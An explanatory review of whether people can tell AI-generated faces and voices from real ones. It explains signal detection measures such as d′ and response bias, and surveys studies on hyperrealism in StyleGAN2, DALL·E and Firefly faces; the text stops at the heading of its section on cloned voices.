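# Can people tell synthetic faces and voices from real ones? Sensitivity, bias and overconfidence in human detection

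## How is detection skill separated from suspicion?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can produce synthetic faces and voices that are hard to tell from photographs and recordings of real people. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, mention fake social media accounts that used synthetic portraits to look credible and then harassed their targets. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, add identity theft and the imitation of politicians' voices during election campaigns. Much detection software cannot run during a live conversation, and most people have no access to it, so the first check is often a person looking or listening.

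In most of these experiments, a participant sees or hears a series of items, some synthetic and some genuine, and says which each one is. The answers depend on how well the participant perceives a difference between the two kinds and on how ready they are to call something synthetic when in doubt. Signal detection theory is the standard way to measure the two separately. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to study signals in noisy communication channels. David Green and John Swets set out its use in psychology in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), and Neil Macmillan and Douglas Creelman wrote a widely used handbook, *Detection Theory: A User's Guide* (1991).

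### Two listeners with the same score

Suppose two people each listen to 100 voice clips, 50 synthetic and 50 genuine, and each gets 70 right. One is suspicious and labels 40 of the synthetic clips and 20 of the genuine ones as synthetic. The other is trusting and labels only 30 of the synthetic clips and 10 of the genuine ones as synthetic.

When a person calls an item synthetic, the answer is a hit if the item is synthetic and a false alarm if it is genuine. The suspicious listener therefore has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 40%, while the trusting listener's rates are 60% and 20%.

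The two listeners are equally good at telling fake clips from genuine ones. Their sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is about 1.10. They differ in response bias, written c, which is about −0.29 for the suspicious listener and +0.29 for the trusting one. Reporting only accuracy on fakes would make the suspicious listener look much better, by 80% to 60%, while reporting only accuracy on genuine clips would make the trusting listener look better by the same margin.

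The two listeners have the same overall accuracy only because their leanings are equally strong in opposite directions. Accuracy is still a common measure. In *Replacing the Orchestra?*, Kopiez, Wolf and colleagues (2016) asked 602 people whether passages of Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* came from a live orchestra or from a computer playing sampled instrument sounds. They counted the imitation as convincing if listeners got fewer than 70% of answers right. Both listeners above would be exactly at that threshold, and the study's average was 72.5%. Kopiez and colleagues also calculated d′ and c, because the share of correct answers alone doesn't fully describe people's responses.

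### Two humps and a threshold

The theory assumes that every clip gives the listener some evidence that it is synthetic, such as a slightly too even rhythm or a consonant that sounds wrong. The amount varies because some clips are better imitations than others and because the listener's attention comes and goes. If we plot the clips by amount of evidence, from none on the left to strong on the right, the genuine ones form a bell-shaped curve. The synthetic ones form a second curve, further to the right if the listener perceives any difference. The two curves usually overlap, so some genuine clips sound more artificial than some synthetic ones.

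The listener then needs a threshold, a point on the line above which the answer is "synthetic". The hit rate is the share of the synthetic hump that lies above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of the genuine hump that lies above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the hit rate can rise while the false alarm rate falls only if the humps overlap less.

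Researchers can't observe the humps directly, so they infer them from the two rates using z, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The position is measured from the middle in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. For example, z(80%) is the point with 80% of the area under the curve to its left, which is 0.842 standard deviations above the middle. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Because the curve is symmetrical, z(20%) is −0.842. Similarly, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(40%) is −0.253. The same difference in percentage points covers a larger distance near the ends of the scale: going from 50% to 60% covers about 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% covers 1.10.

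The two measures are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

For the suspicious listener, d′ = 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.095, and c = −½ (0.842 − 0.253) = −0.29. For the trusting listener, d′ = 0.253 − (−0.842) = 1.095, and c = −½ (0.253 − 0.842) = +0.29.

The formulas can be derived by placing the middle of the genuine hump at 0, the middle of the synthetic hump at d′, and the threshold at t. The false alarm rate is the share of the genuine hump above t, so its z is −t. The z of the hit rate is d′ − t. Subtracting the first z from the second cancels t and leaves d′, the distance between the humps. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives t − d′/2, which is how far the threshold lies from the halfway point between the humps, where an unbiased listener would put it.

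A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the two kinds apart. A negative d′ means the person answers "synthetic" more often for genuine items than for synthetic ones. Hits of 40% and false alarms of 60%, for example, give a d′ of −0.51. In one participant, this can come from bad luck over a few trials or from mixing up the response buttons. Across a whole group, it means the synthetic items look or sound more genuine than the genuine ones, which researchers call hyperrealism. A positive c means the person leans towards answering "genuine", and a negative c towards "synthetic". Some older work reports bias as β, the ratio of the heights of the two humps at the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now prefer c, partly because it, unlike β, does not change with sensitivity.

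If d′ stays fixed while the threshold moves, the pairs of hit and false alarm rates trace a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The five rows below are points on one such curve, so they could all come from the same person on different days.

| Person | False alarms | Hits | c | Correct on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very suspicious | 70% | 95% | −1.07 | 62% |
| The suspicious listener | 40% | 80% | −0.29 | 70% |
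| No leaning | 29% | 71% | 0 | 71% |
| The trusting listener | 20% | 60% | +0.29 | 70% |
| Very trusting | 5% | 29% | +1.10 | 62% |

Hits run from 29% to 95% with no change in skill, and overall accuracy moves by nine points. (Which row is best depends on the costs of each mistake and on the base rate, the share of synthetic items among everything the person judges.)

Mistaking a movement along the curve for a change in skill has had practical consequences in other fields. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The profession found this disturbing and mysterious until it emerged that the disagreements arose partly because radiologists used different thresholds. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their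 threshold has changed. In those cases, remedies for declining perception would not help.

Police line-ups are a more serious case. For decades psychologists compared line-up procedures by dividing hits by false alarms, and concluded that witnesses do better when they see the faces one at a time. Many police departments changed their procedures as a result. In *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) explain that this ratio mostly reflects how cautious the witness is. In the table above, the ratio ranges from 1.4 to 5.8 for a single level of skill. When researchers measured the whole curve, witnesses did, if anything, better when they saw the faces together.

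There is reason to expect bias in judgements of faces and voices too. Ivory and colleagues cite Truth-Default Theory, according to which people assume that what they encounter is authentic until something makes them suspicious. Brady and colleagues note that, in memory research, people differ in their thresholds and each person's bias is fairly stable. A group that catches more synthetic faces than another may therefore just be warier, so the false alarm rate is the first thing to check.

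### The pair test

Researchers can also avoid the threshold by using a pair test, which psychologists call two-alternative forced choice. The participant sees or hears one synthetic and one genuine item together and has to say which is which. Gray and colleagues showed two faces side by side and asked for the synthetic one. Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025), in *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, showed the pair for a second and a half on most trials and asked for the genuine one. The two questions are equivalent because either answer implies the other.

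In the model, the participant has a reading of the evidence that each item is synthetic and picks the item with the higher reading. A trusting person who finds nearly everything genuine still has to pick one, and their trust applies equally to both items, so it does not affect which seems more artificial. This is why Gray and colleagues say that decisional bias cannot drive the result. Hyperrealism can still affect the result, and should, because it concerns the items themselves. If the synthetic face in a pair tends to look more genuine than the photograph, people will score below 50%.

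The conversion to d′ follows from the same picture. The difference between the two readings is on average d′. Each reading has a standard deviation of 1, and the difference between two independent readings of that kind has a standard deviation of √2. The participant is right whenever the difference comes out positive, which gives:

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

The two listeners above, each with a d′ of 1.095, should get about 78% right in a pair test. This equals the area under their ROC curve, 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 is pure guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The same listeners got 70% right with single clips, so percentages from the two kinds of test are comparable only after conversion to d′.

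One weakness of pair tests is that people can favour one side of the screen, which lowers their scores. Brady and colleagues cite a study of word memory in which participants tended to choose the word on the left, sometimes without considering the other, and an eye-tracking study in which some people answered without looking at both options. Researchers can counter this by putting the right answer on each side about equally often and checking afterwards for lopsided answers. Chow and colleagues put the genuine face on the right in 39 of their 75 trials. A larger drawback is that pair tests don't measure c. A phone call or a profile picture comes without a genuine version to compare it with, and how a person reacts to it depends on their threshold as well as their skill.

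### Which item counts as the signal

To use the formulas, the researcher must decide which kind of item counts as the "signal". Gray and colleagues treated the synthetic face as the signal, so a hit is a synthetic face correctly called "not real". Kopiez and colleagues also treated their sampled orchestra as the signal. Ivory and colleagues instead used the genuine face or voice, so a hit is a genuine item that the participant calls real, and a positive c means a leaning towards "synthetic".

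Treating the genuine item as the signal, rather than the synthetic one, reverses the sign of c but doesn't change d′. The new hit rate is 100% minus the old false alarm rate, and the new false alarm rate is 100% minus the old hit rate. Subtracting a rate from 100% reverses the sign of its z. These sign changes cancel in the formula for d′ because the two rates also swap places.

With the genuine clip as the signal, the suspicious listener has a hit rate of 60%, a false alarm rate of 20% and a c of +0.29. The trusting listener has the same figures when the synthetic clip is the signal, so a reader who did not check the coding would mistake a suspicious listener for a trusting one. Stanislaw and Todorov also warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c.

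From here on, the synthetic item is the signal. A positive c means a bias towards answering "genuine", and a negative c means a bias towards answering "synthetic". The sign of c is reversed for studies that used the opposite coding.

### Limits of d′

Calculating d′ from one hit rate and one false alarm rate requires assuming that the distributions of evidence for real and synthetic items are both bell-shaped and equally wide. If they are not, d′ changes with the threshold, even though it is meant not to depend on the threshold.

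Two people who detect synthetic faces equally well can have different d′ scores. Suppose that one synthetic face in ten has a mangled ear, which everyone notices, and that nobody can tell the other nine from photographs. A cautious participant calls the mangled faces synthetic and says "synthetic" for only 1% of the rest. This participant has 10.9% hits, 1% false alarms and a d′ of 1.09. A second participant also picks out the mangled faces but guesses "synthetic" for half of the rest, which gives 55% hits, 50% false alarms and a d′ of 0.13. Both would get 55% right in a pair test.

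Brady and colleagues give an example from memory research, modelled on real data, in which the person with the better memory gets the lower d′. Tim recognises 900 of 1,000 objects that he saw earlier but also "recognises" 500 of 1,000 that he did not see, which gives him a d′ of 1.28. John's figures are 800 and 150, which give him a d′ of 1.88. In the full table of memory strengths behind the example, Tim is better at every threshold. If he had been as cautious as John, he would have had 850 hits and 100 false alarms, and a d′ of 2.32. In a simulated pair test, Tim gets 87.8% right and John 78.9%.

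Researchers can check the assumption by asking for graded answers, such as ratings on a six-point scale from "surely genuine" to "surely synthetic". Each boundary between ratings serves as a threshold and gives one point on the ROC curve. In a worked example of this kind by Stanislaw and Todorov, one hypothetical participant's d′ ranges from 0.84 to 1.86, depending on where the researcher draws the line between "yes" and "no". A different measure, meta-d′, is used to assess how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

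Brady and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare people using pair tests or full ROC curves, not plain yes/no questions. In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein argue for replacing d′ altogether with dₐ, which allows the humps to differ in width. These criticisms come from memory research, where the humps are known to be unequal, and how far they apply to synthetic faces and voices will depend on the items. Existing results still have value. Brady and colleagues recommend d′ as the default when only yes/no data exist, because real ROC curves look more like those implied by d′ than those implied by its rivals. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when two people or groups have very different false alarm rates, as Tim and John do. When their false alarm rates are about equal, the one with more hits is better at that threshold, whatever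 the shape of the humps.

A smaller technical problem arises when someone makes no mistakes of one kind. The z of 0% or 100% is infinite, so researchers adjust these rates slightly. One rule replaces 0% with 1/(2N) and 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items of that kind. Another, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of items of each kind, for every participant. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two rules in simulations, and Stanislaw and Todorov conclude from it that the log-linear rule may be better. The value of N can also change the scores of very good listeners. Kopiez and colleagues played ten clips of each kind but set N to 20, the total, which would give a perfect listener a d′ of 3.92 instead of the 3.29 they would get with N set to ten.

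A d′ calculated from a study's average hit and false alarm rates will usually be lower than the average of its participants' own d′ values. The very suspicious and the very trusting person in the table both have a d′ of about 1.10, but their average hit rate of 62% and average false alarm rate of 37.5% give a d′ of only 0.62. Brady and colleagues explain that the ROC curve bends, so the average of two points on it lies below the curve. The more people differ in their thresholds, the larger the gap. Brady and colleagues think this is unlikely to reverse a comparison between two conditions.

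Individual participants' scores are also imprecise. Ivory and colleagues showed each person 20 synthetic and 20 genuine faces. With so few items, a d′ of 1.10 has a standard error of about 0.43 by the usual approximation, so the person's true value could plausibly lie between 0.3 and 1.9. With 80 items of each kind, the standard error falls to about 0.21. Group averages are much more precise, but a short test is not a reliable way to rank individuals.

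### What people are judging

A person's d′ is measured on a particular set of items, and the sets differ between studies. Many of the synthetic faces come from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One produces images, the other is trained to tell them from real photographs, and the first improves until its images pass as real. The best-known family is Nvidia's StyleGAN. Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3, the most advanced version when they collected their data. Chow and colleagues chose a relatively early GAN because if everyone does badly on a test, it can't be used to tell who is better. Diffusion models, a newer method, learn to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. Ivory and colleagues used synthetic faces from one of these models, Adobe Firefly.

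Synthetic voices are either generic, belonging to no real person, or clones of a particular person. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made both kinds with tools from ElevenLabs. For the generic voices, they chose a gender, an age and an accent, and the software generated a speaker. For the clones, they supplied about four minutes of recorded sentences from each of 40 real speakers. All the voices then read sentences from the same short text.

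Researchers often remove flawed items before the test. Lavan and colleagues listened for artefacts, the audible or visible flaws that a model leaves behind, and regenerated any clip in which they heard one over the speech. They argue that someone who wanted to deceive people would do the same. They also removed breaths and background noise from the human recordings and avoided clips with reading mistakes. This keeps the comparison fair, but it may also remove cues that listeners use, since Ivory and colleagues list breathing and background noise among the cues they drew from earlier research on how people judge voices. Instead of screening by eye, Chow and colleagues kept the pairs of faces that best distinguished good participants from poor ones, which also removed most images with obvious artefacts. The same people would have a higher d′ on a set that included the flawed items.

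The genuine and synthetic sets can also differ in ways unrelated to how realistic the faces are. Gray and colleagues found that their genuine photographs were slightly more saturated than the synthetic ones (0.36 against 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1) but did not differ significantly in brightness or contrast. Chow and colleagues estimated that 17% of their genuine faces were older adults, against 5% of the synthetic ones. A participant who knew nothing about AI and always picked the older face in each pair as genuine would probably have scored a little above chance.

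## Can people tell AI-generated faces from photographs?

In 2022, people seemed unable to tell AI-generated faces from photographs. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) matched 400 faces generated by Nvidia's StyleGAN2 with 400 photographs of people of similar age, race, gender and overall appearance. Each of 315 paid participants judged 128 faces, one at a time, as real or synthetic. On average they got 48.2% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

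People were already using such faces to deceive. Before the 2020 US presidential election, a 17-year-old student invented a candidate for Congress and opened a Twitter account for him, with a portrait from a website that shows a new StyleGAN face every time the page loads. Twitter verified the account. Nightingale and Farid tested whether such a portrait would convince an ordinary user, and participants' score of 48.2% suggested that it easily would. In a separate experiment, participants also rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy than the photographs.

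For a quarter of the faces in this study, people did see a difference between the two kinds of face, although a score close to 50% can suggest that they saw none.

### One average, two results

*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed Nightingale and Farid's data by the race of the faces, which were divided equally among White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. Participants judged 69.5% of the White synthetic faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the White photographs. For the other three groups combined, the figures were 50.5% for synthetic faces and 51.3% for photographs, a difference well within what chance would produce.

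These figures account for the original average almost exactly. Participants were right about 30.5% of the White synthetic faces and 52.2% of the White photographs, which averages to 41.4% for White faces. They were right about 50.4% of the other faces. Weighting White faces by one quarter and the others by three quarters gives 48.1%. Participants therefore did about as well as guessing on most of the faces, but were wrong more often than right on the White ones.

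The mean d′ for White faces was −0.59. As usual, calculating d′ from the group's average rates gives a value closer to zero, about −0.45. Nearly three quarters of Nightingale and Farid's participants were White, but Miller and colleagues found no significant difference between how White and non-White participants judged the White faces.

Miller and colleagues then repeated the test with 124 new participants and the same 200 White faces. The participants were United States residents aged 18 to 50, all White because people often process faces of other races less well. Each participant saw 50 synthetic faces and 50 photographs, either all male or all female, with no time limit. Participants judged 65.9% of the synthetic faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be human, and the mean d′ was −0.49. About three quarters of them had a d′ below zero, and the best participant got 80% right.

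Participants' answers about individual faces were often far from an even split. Of the five faces they most often called human, four were synthetic, and 93% of those who saw the top one took it for a real person. Of the five they most often called AI-generated, four were photographs. One man's photograph was called AI-generated by 90% of the people who saw it.

### A wrong label is not a guess

Participants judged 69.5% of the White synthetic faces to be real, but only 52.2% of the White photographs. Trust alone can't explain this gap, because a trusting guesser would call both kinds real about equally often. Participants must have responded to some difference between the two kinds of image and taken it as a sign of the wrong kind.

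Miller and colleagues' 124 participants got 42.6% of their answers right, which is worse than guessing. Reversing every answer would have raised their score to 57.4%, while a guesser would still score 50%. They had no way of knowing that reversing their answers would help, because nobody told them whether they were right, and those who made the most mistakes about synthetic faces were also the most confident.

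Two other results support this. Gray and colleagues' untrained participants scored below chance even in pair tests, where a bias towards answering "genuine" does not affect the score. Different groups of people also tend to doubt the same photographs. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, showed 96 of Nightingale and Farid's photographs to 110 new participants and compared their scores on each one with those of the original participants. The correlation was 0.66, where 1 is a perfect correlation and random guessing would give about 0.

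### Which features misled people

To find out what participants were responding to, Miller and colleagues asked another 610 people to rate the same 200 faces. They did not tell these raters that any of the faces were synthetic, and they excluded the 44 who guessed. Each rater scored the faces of one sex from 0 to 100 on a single attribute, such as how proportional or how memorable each face was. Four of the 14 attributes came from psychological theory, and most of the others came from the reasons that participants in the previous experiment had given for their answers.

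The researchers then compared each face's average ratings with the share of people who had judged it human. The 14 attributes accounted for 62% of the variation in that share between faces. People were more likely to judge a face human if it was well proportioned, had eyes that seemed alive and felt familiar. They were less likely to if it was memorable, symmetrical, attractive or smooth-skinned.

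An attribute can mislead people only if it differs between AI-generated and real faces and also affects their judgement. Miller and colleagues tested these conditions separately with a lens model, a method that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik in the 1950s. Six attributes met both conditions. In the table, attributes with negative effects pushed people towards the wrong answer, and those with positive effects pushed them towards the right one. The effects are standardised, so their sizes are comparable.

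| Attribute | Synthetic faces were | People took this as a sign of | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportions | more proportional | a human | −0.47 |
| Familiarity | more familiar | a human | −0.11 |
| Memorability | less memorable | a human | −0.10 |
| Attractiveness | more attractive | AI | +0.15 |
| Symmetry | more symmetrical | AI | +0.15 |
| Lighting and shadows | more consistent | AI | +0.07 |

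Facial proportions misled participants most, because they took well-proportioned faces to be human when good proportions were more typical of the synthetic faces. Skin smoothness strongly influenced their judgements but barely affected their accuracy, because it differed little between synthetic and real faces. Image quality, expressiveness and how average a face looked did differ between the two, but participants did not use them.

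The 14 attributes explain less than half of the hyperrealism effect, although Miller and colleagues say they explain most of it. The total effect was −0.41, and −0.22 remained after the model had taken all 14 into account. The remaining effect came from something that the raters did not score, perhaps details such as ears or glasses, which a few participants had mentioned.

The researchers also gave the average ratings to a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on nine tenths of the faces with the correct labels, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until it had classified every face. It correctly classified 93 of the 100 synthetic faces and 95 of the 100 photographs, or 94% overall. That corresponds to a d′ of about 3.1, compared with −0.49 for the people who judged the faces directly.

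The comparison slightly favors the program because it used the pooled ratings of about 20 people per attribute, which are much steadier than one person's impression. It was also trained and tested on faces from the same generator. But its only information about each face came from human raters. They perceived enough to tell the faces apart, and the program's main advantage was that it had learned whether each attribute suggested a real or a synthetic face.

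### Are synthetic faces convincing because they are average?

Miller and colleagues explain these results with face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. In this theory, the mind represents each face as a point in a space whose dimensions are the ways faces vary, though nobody knows exactly what those dimensions are. The average face lies at the centre, most faces cluster around it, and distinctive ones lie further out. Distinctive faces are easy to remember because they have few neighbours. Faces near the centre are easy to confuse with one another, but they tend to feel familiar and look attractive.

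An image generator learns the most common patterns in its training photographs, so Miller and colleagues expected it to produce faces that are unusually close to average. Nvidia trained StyleGAN2 on photographs from Flickr, and about 69% of the people in them were White, so the generator should have learned the typical White face particularly well. On this account, people mistake its White faces for real ones because they look especially typical.

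Part of this is well supported. Miller and colleagues' raters found the synthetic faces more average, familiar and attractive than the photographs, but less memorable. *Too good to be true* (Dunn and colleagues, 2026) used neural networks trained to recognise people, and also found that the synthetic faces were nearer the centre of face-space.

The link between averageness and mistaken judgements is much weaker. In Miller and colleagues' own data, how average a face looked had almost no effect on whether people judged it human after accounting for the other attributes. Dunn and colleagues found that people with exceptional face recognition ability were more likely to call a face AI-generated if it was close to the centre. Ordinary participants showed no such pattern.

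Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested the link directly on 400 photographs, 400 StyleGAN2 faces and 400 faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. The judgements came from an experiment by McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*. Ivory and Nightingale used software to locate 478 points on each face, such as the corners of the eyes, and averaged their positions across the photographs of each combination of gender and race to obtain eight typical faces. They then measured how far each of the 1,200 faces was from the typical face of its group.

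Both kinds of synthetic face were more average than the photographs. But within the 24 combinations of source, gender and race, Ivory and Nightingale found no significant relationship between how average a face was and how often people classified it correctly. They conclude that averageness had minimal influence on accuracy.

"Minimal" is a fair description of averageness's influence, although it is probably not zero. Each combination contained only 50 faces, too few to reveal a small effect. For StyleGAN2 faces, all eight estimates were in the direction that face-space theory predicts, which would happen only about once in 256 times if averageness made no difference. On average, StyleGAN2 faces that were one standard deviation more average were detected about three percentage points less often. But StyleGAN2 faces were only about half a standard deviation more average than the photographs,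 so this would explain one or two points of the 17-point gap that Miller and colleagues found for White faces. The 478 facial points record only shape. Ivory and Nightingale did not measure how average the skin texture or lighting was, and these might matter more.

Familiarity has better support. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, showed 54 people a series of faces and later tested their memory with pairs of one face they had seen and one they had not. When a pair contained a synthetic face and a photograph, participants chose correctly 79.8% of the time if they had seen the synthetic face, but 58.2% of the time if they had seen the photograph. So they chose the synthetic face in about 61% of these mixed pairs, although it was the right answer in half of them. Sulimani and colleagues interpret this as better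 memory for synthetic faces, but it could equally mean that synthetic faces felt familiar whether or not people had seen them. Accuracy was lower when both faces were synthetic (65.5%) than when both were photographs (74.8%), as one would expect if synthetic faces are easier to confuse with one another.

### Hyperrealism beyond White faces

*Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026) found that hyperrealism did not appear mainly with White faces, and that its degree for a given set of faces varied with what people compared them with. The make-up of StyleGAN2's training data therefore cannot fully explain hyperrealism. Participants saw a synthetic face and a photograph together. The photographs were poor-quality webcam pictures, and Gauthier used ChatGPT-4o to make synthetic faces that imitated their look.

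In a study with 68 participants, the two faces in each pair differed in race and gender. In another study with 101 participants, Gauthier rearranged the same faces so that each pair matched in race and gender. In both studies, most people mistook the synthetic faces for real ones, including those that weren't White. They made this mistake significantly more often when the pairs matched.

Because the faces did not change, Gauthier attributes the increase to how they were paired. When two faces match in race and gender, people have fewer differences to look at, and the most noticeable is that the synthetic face looks more polished than a poor webcam picture. People appear to take polish as a sign of a real photograph, which resembles what Miller and colleagues found for proportions. Different participants saw the two kinds of pairs, so some of the increase could come from differences between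 the people.

Gauthier also reports that most participants had a d′ far from zero, whether positive or negative, so they could tell the two kinds of face apart. But some consistently took the synthetic faces for real and the real ones for synthetic. Participants with better general object recognition were more likely to know which kind was which.

These experiments used a different generator and much worse photographs, so they do not refute Miller and colleagues' account of StyleGAN2, but Gauthier concludes that the account is insufficient. A generator's output can look more real than photographs even if the generator does not favour White faces, and the quality of the photographs matters as much as that of the synthetic faces. A scammer's synthetic portrait may look more genuine beside a stranger's blurred webcam picture than beside a studio photograph.

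### Older adults and the anterior insula

In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida studied hyperrealism in younger and older adults and looked for signs of it in the brain. They analysed the answers of 61 people aged 18 to 37 and 86 people aged 60 to 89. Each participant lay in a scanner and saw 40 StyleGAN2 faces and 40 photographs, one at a time for three seconds, all against a grey background. After each face, they had three seconds to rate it on an 11-point scale from certainly fake to certainly real, which the researchers coded as −5 to +5.

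| Age group | Photographs | Synthetic faces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 37 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 60 to 89 | 0.17 | 1.28 | 1.11 |

Both groups rated the synthetic faces as more real than the photographs. The difference was small among the younger participants, at a quarter of a point, and more than four times as large among the older ones. The two groups gave the photographs almost the same rating, so the older participants were more trusting of the synthetic faces in particular, not of faces in general. Washburn and colleagues had expected this, because older people rely more on a feeling of familiarity when they judge faces.

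The choice of faces also matters for the averageness explanation. Nvidia's software has a truncation setting that pulls generated faces towards the average. Washburn and colleagues left it off, then discarded faces with obvious artefacts by hand. They still found hyperrealism, although discarding the odd-looking faces may have made the remaining set somewhat more average.

The scans recorded changes in blood flow, which indicate how active each part of the brain is. Washburn and colleagues looked at the anterior insula, a region deep inside each side of the brain that earlier studies had linked with noticing important events and with responses to untrustworthy faces. In the 126 participants with usable scans, it was less active for faces they rated as more real, and less active for synthetic faces than for photographs. Washburn and colleagues interpret this as a muted warning signal and call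 it a mechanism of hyperrealism.

The scans alone do not establish that lower activity in the anterior insula caused the ratings. Participants rated synthetic faces as more real, and the insula was less active for faces they rated as more real, so it would be less active for synthetic faces whatever caused the ratings. The analysis covered the whole six seconds in which a participant looked at a face and rated it, so it is hard to say whether the lower activity led to the judgement or followed from it.

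Activity in the insula does not explain the effect of age either, since it did not differ significantly between the age groups even though the older participants' bias was much stronger. Washburn and colleagues suggest that the insula may become less sensitive with age, or that other areas involved in seeing faces may account for the difference. In some of those areas, the difference in activity between synthetic faces and photographs was larger in the younger participants.

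Natalie Ebner, who led the research, described people as "actively being drawn in the wrong direction" in the University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026). The ratings of both age groups fit this description. The article's explanation that generators make each face as an average of many others is less accurate. A GAN produces new faces from patterns it has learned, and Ivory and Nightingale found that these faces are only moderately more average than real ones.

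### How far the StyleGAN results apply to newer generators

Much of the evidence comes from studies of faces made with StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020. Many people now make synthetic faces by describing what they want to a diffusion model or a chatbot, and experiments on faces from these newer tools have produced conflicting results.

Kramer and colleagues found hyperrealism again. They gave ChatGPT each of their 96 photographs and asked it to invent a new person with the same gender and ethnicity, in a similar setting and under similar lighting. ChatGPT's GPT-4o model passed the request to DALL·E, OpenAI's diffusion model. Many of the results looked cleaner than the photographs, so the researchers adjusted the blur, colour, brightness and contrast to match. No participant saw both a photograph and its synthetic counterpart.

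The 110 participants got 43% right, with a mean d′ of −0.50 and a c of +0.51, a clear bias towards answering "genuine". The researchers estimated that a typical participant correctly identified 62% of the photographs but only 20% of the synthetic faces. The set contained equal numbers of Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people, as Nightingale and Farid's did. In their study, the gap came entirely from the White faces, and d′ for the whole set was close to zero.

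Faces made with Adobe Firefly gave the opposite result. In McGuire and colleagues' experiment, 169 participants each judged 96 faces and got 58.4% right, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*. Participants found the Firefly faces less realistic than the StyleGAN2 ones. Ivory and colleagues, who used Firefly faces from the same collection, measured a d′ of 0.85 and found no hyperrealism. They suggest that diffusion models may produce more varied faces, and note that their set was racially mixed. Their procedure may also have helped participants tell the faces apart, because they first saw labelled examples of both kinds and got feedback on a few practice faces, which makes people less likely to swap the labels.

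The Firefly faces looked less realistic, but people rated them the most trustworthy. When McGuire and colleagues asked another group to rate trustworthiness from 1 to 7, photographs averaged 4.03, StyleGAN2 faces 4.36 and Firefly faces 4.70. A person who would identify a face as synthetic in a test might still trust it when they have no reason to wonder whether it is real.

Even with White faces, hyperrealism doesn't always appear. Besides testing memory, Sulimani and colleagues asked participants to classify the faces they had seen as synthetic or real. The synthetic faces came from Generated Photos, a website that produces faces to order, and the photographs came from a research database. All the faces were White, with neutral expressions, and the researchers had converted them to greyscale and cropped them to the inner part of the face. Participants classified about 65% of each kind correctly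 and showed no bias (c = 0.003).

One possible reason is that the synthetic faces were rated a full point more attractive than the photographs on a seven-point scale. Miller and colleagues had found that attractiveness is one of the few attributes people interpret correctly. Two thirds of Sulimani and colleagues' participants also said they relied on skin and other surface texture.

The table below compares these results. Sulimani and colleagues do not report d′, so the figure for Generated Photos comes from their average rates.

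| Synthetic faces | Synthetic judged genuine | Photographs judged genuine | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, White (2022 data) | 69.5% | 52.2% | −0.59 |
| StyleGAN2, White (2023 repeat) | 65.9% | 51.1% | −0.49 |
| StyleGAN2, other races (2022 data) | 50.5% | 51.3% | about 0 |
| ChatGPT with DALL·E, four ethnic groups | 80% | 62% | −0.50 |
| Generated Photos, White, greyscale | 35% | 65% | about 0.76 |
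| Adobe Firefly, four ethnic groups | 43% | 74% | 0.85 |

People judged between 35% and 80% of the synthetic faces to be real, depending on the set, and between 51% and 74% of the photographs. Several of the photograph sets came from the same Flickr collection, so how real a photograph looks depends partly on the other images in the test and on what the researchers tell participants beforehand.

Some claims about newer models rest on tests that can't separate detection skill from response bias. In *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, Hareli and David (2026) made 72 faces with the diffusion model Flux.1-dev and report that participants could not reliably distinguish them from photographs. In their first experiment, each of 606 participants saw one face and rated how likely it was to be AI-generated. Every face was synthetic,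 so the experiment has no false alarm rate and d′ can't be calculated. A low rating could mean that the faces were realistic or that participants tended to judge any face as real.

The StyleGAN2 results are therefore a poor guide to how often people will catch a face from a newer generator. The restriction to White faces may be specific to StyleGAN2 and its training data. The risk of swapped labels does carry over, since Kramer and colleagues and Gauthier both found it with images from ChatGPT. Those images came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. Removing visible flaws should make synthetic faces harder to catch, but whether people will then guess or make systematic errors depends on what differences remain and how people interpret them.

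## Can people tell cloned voices from recordings?

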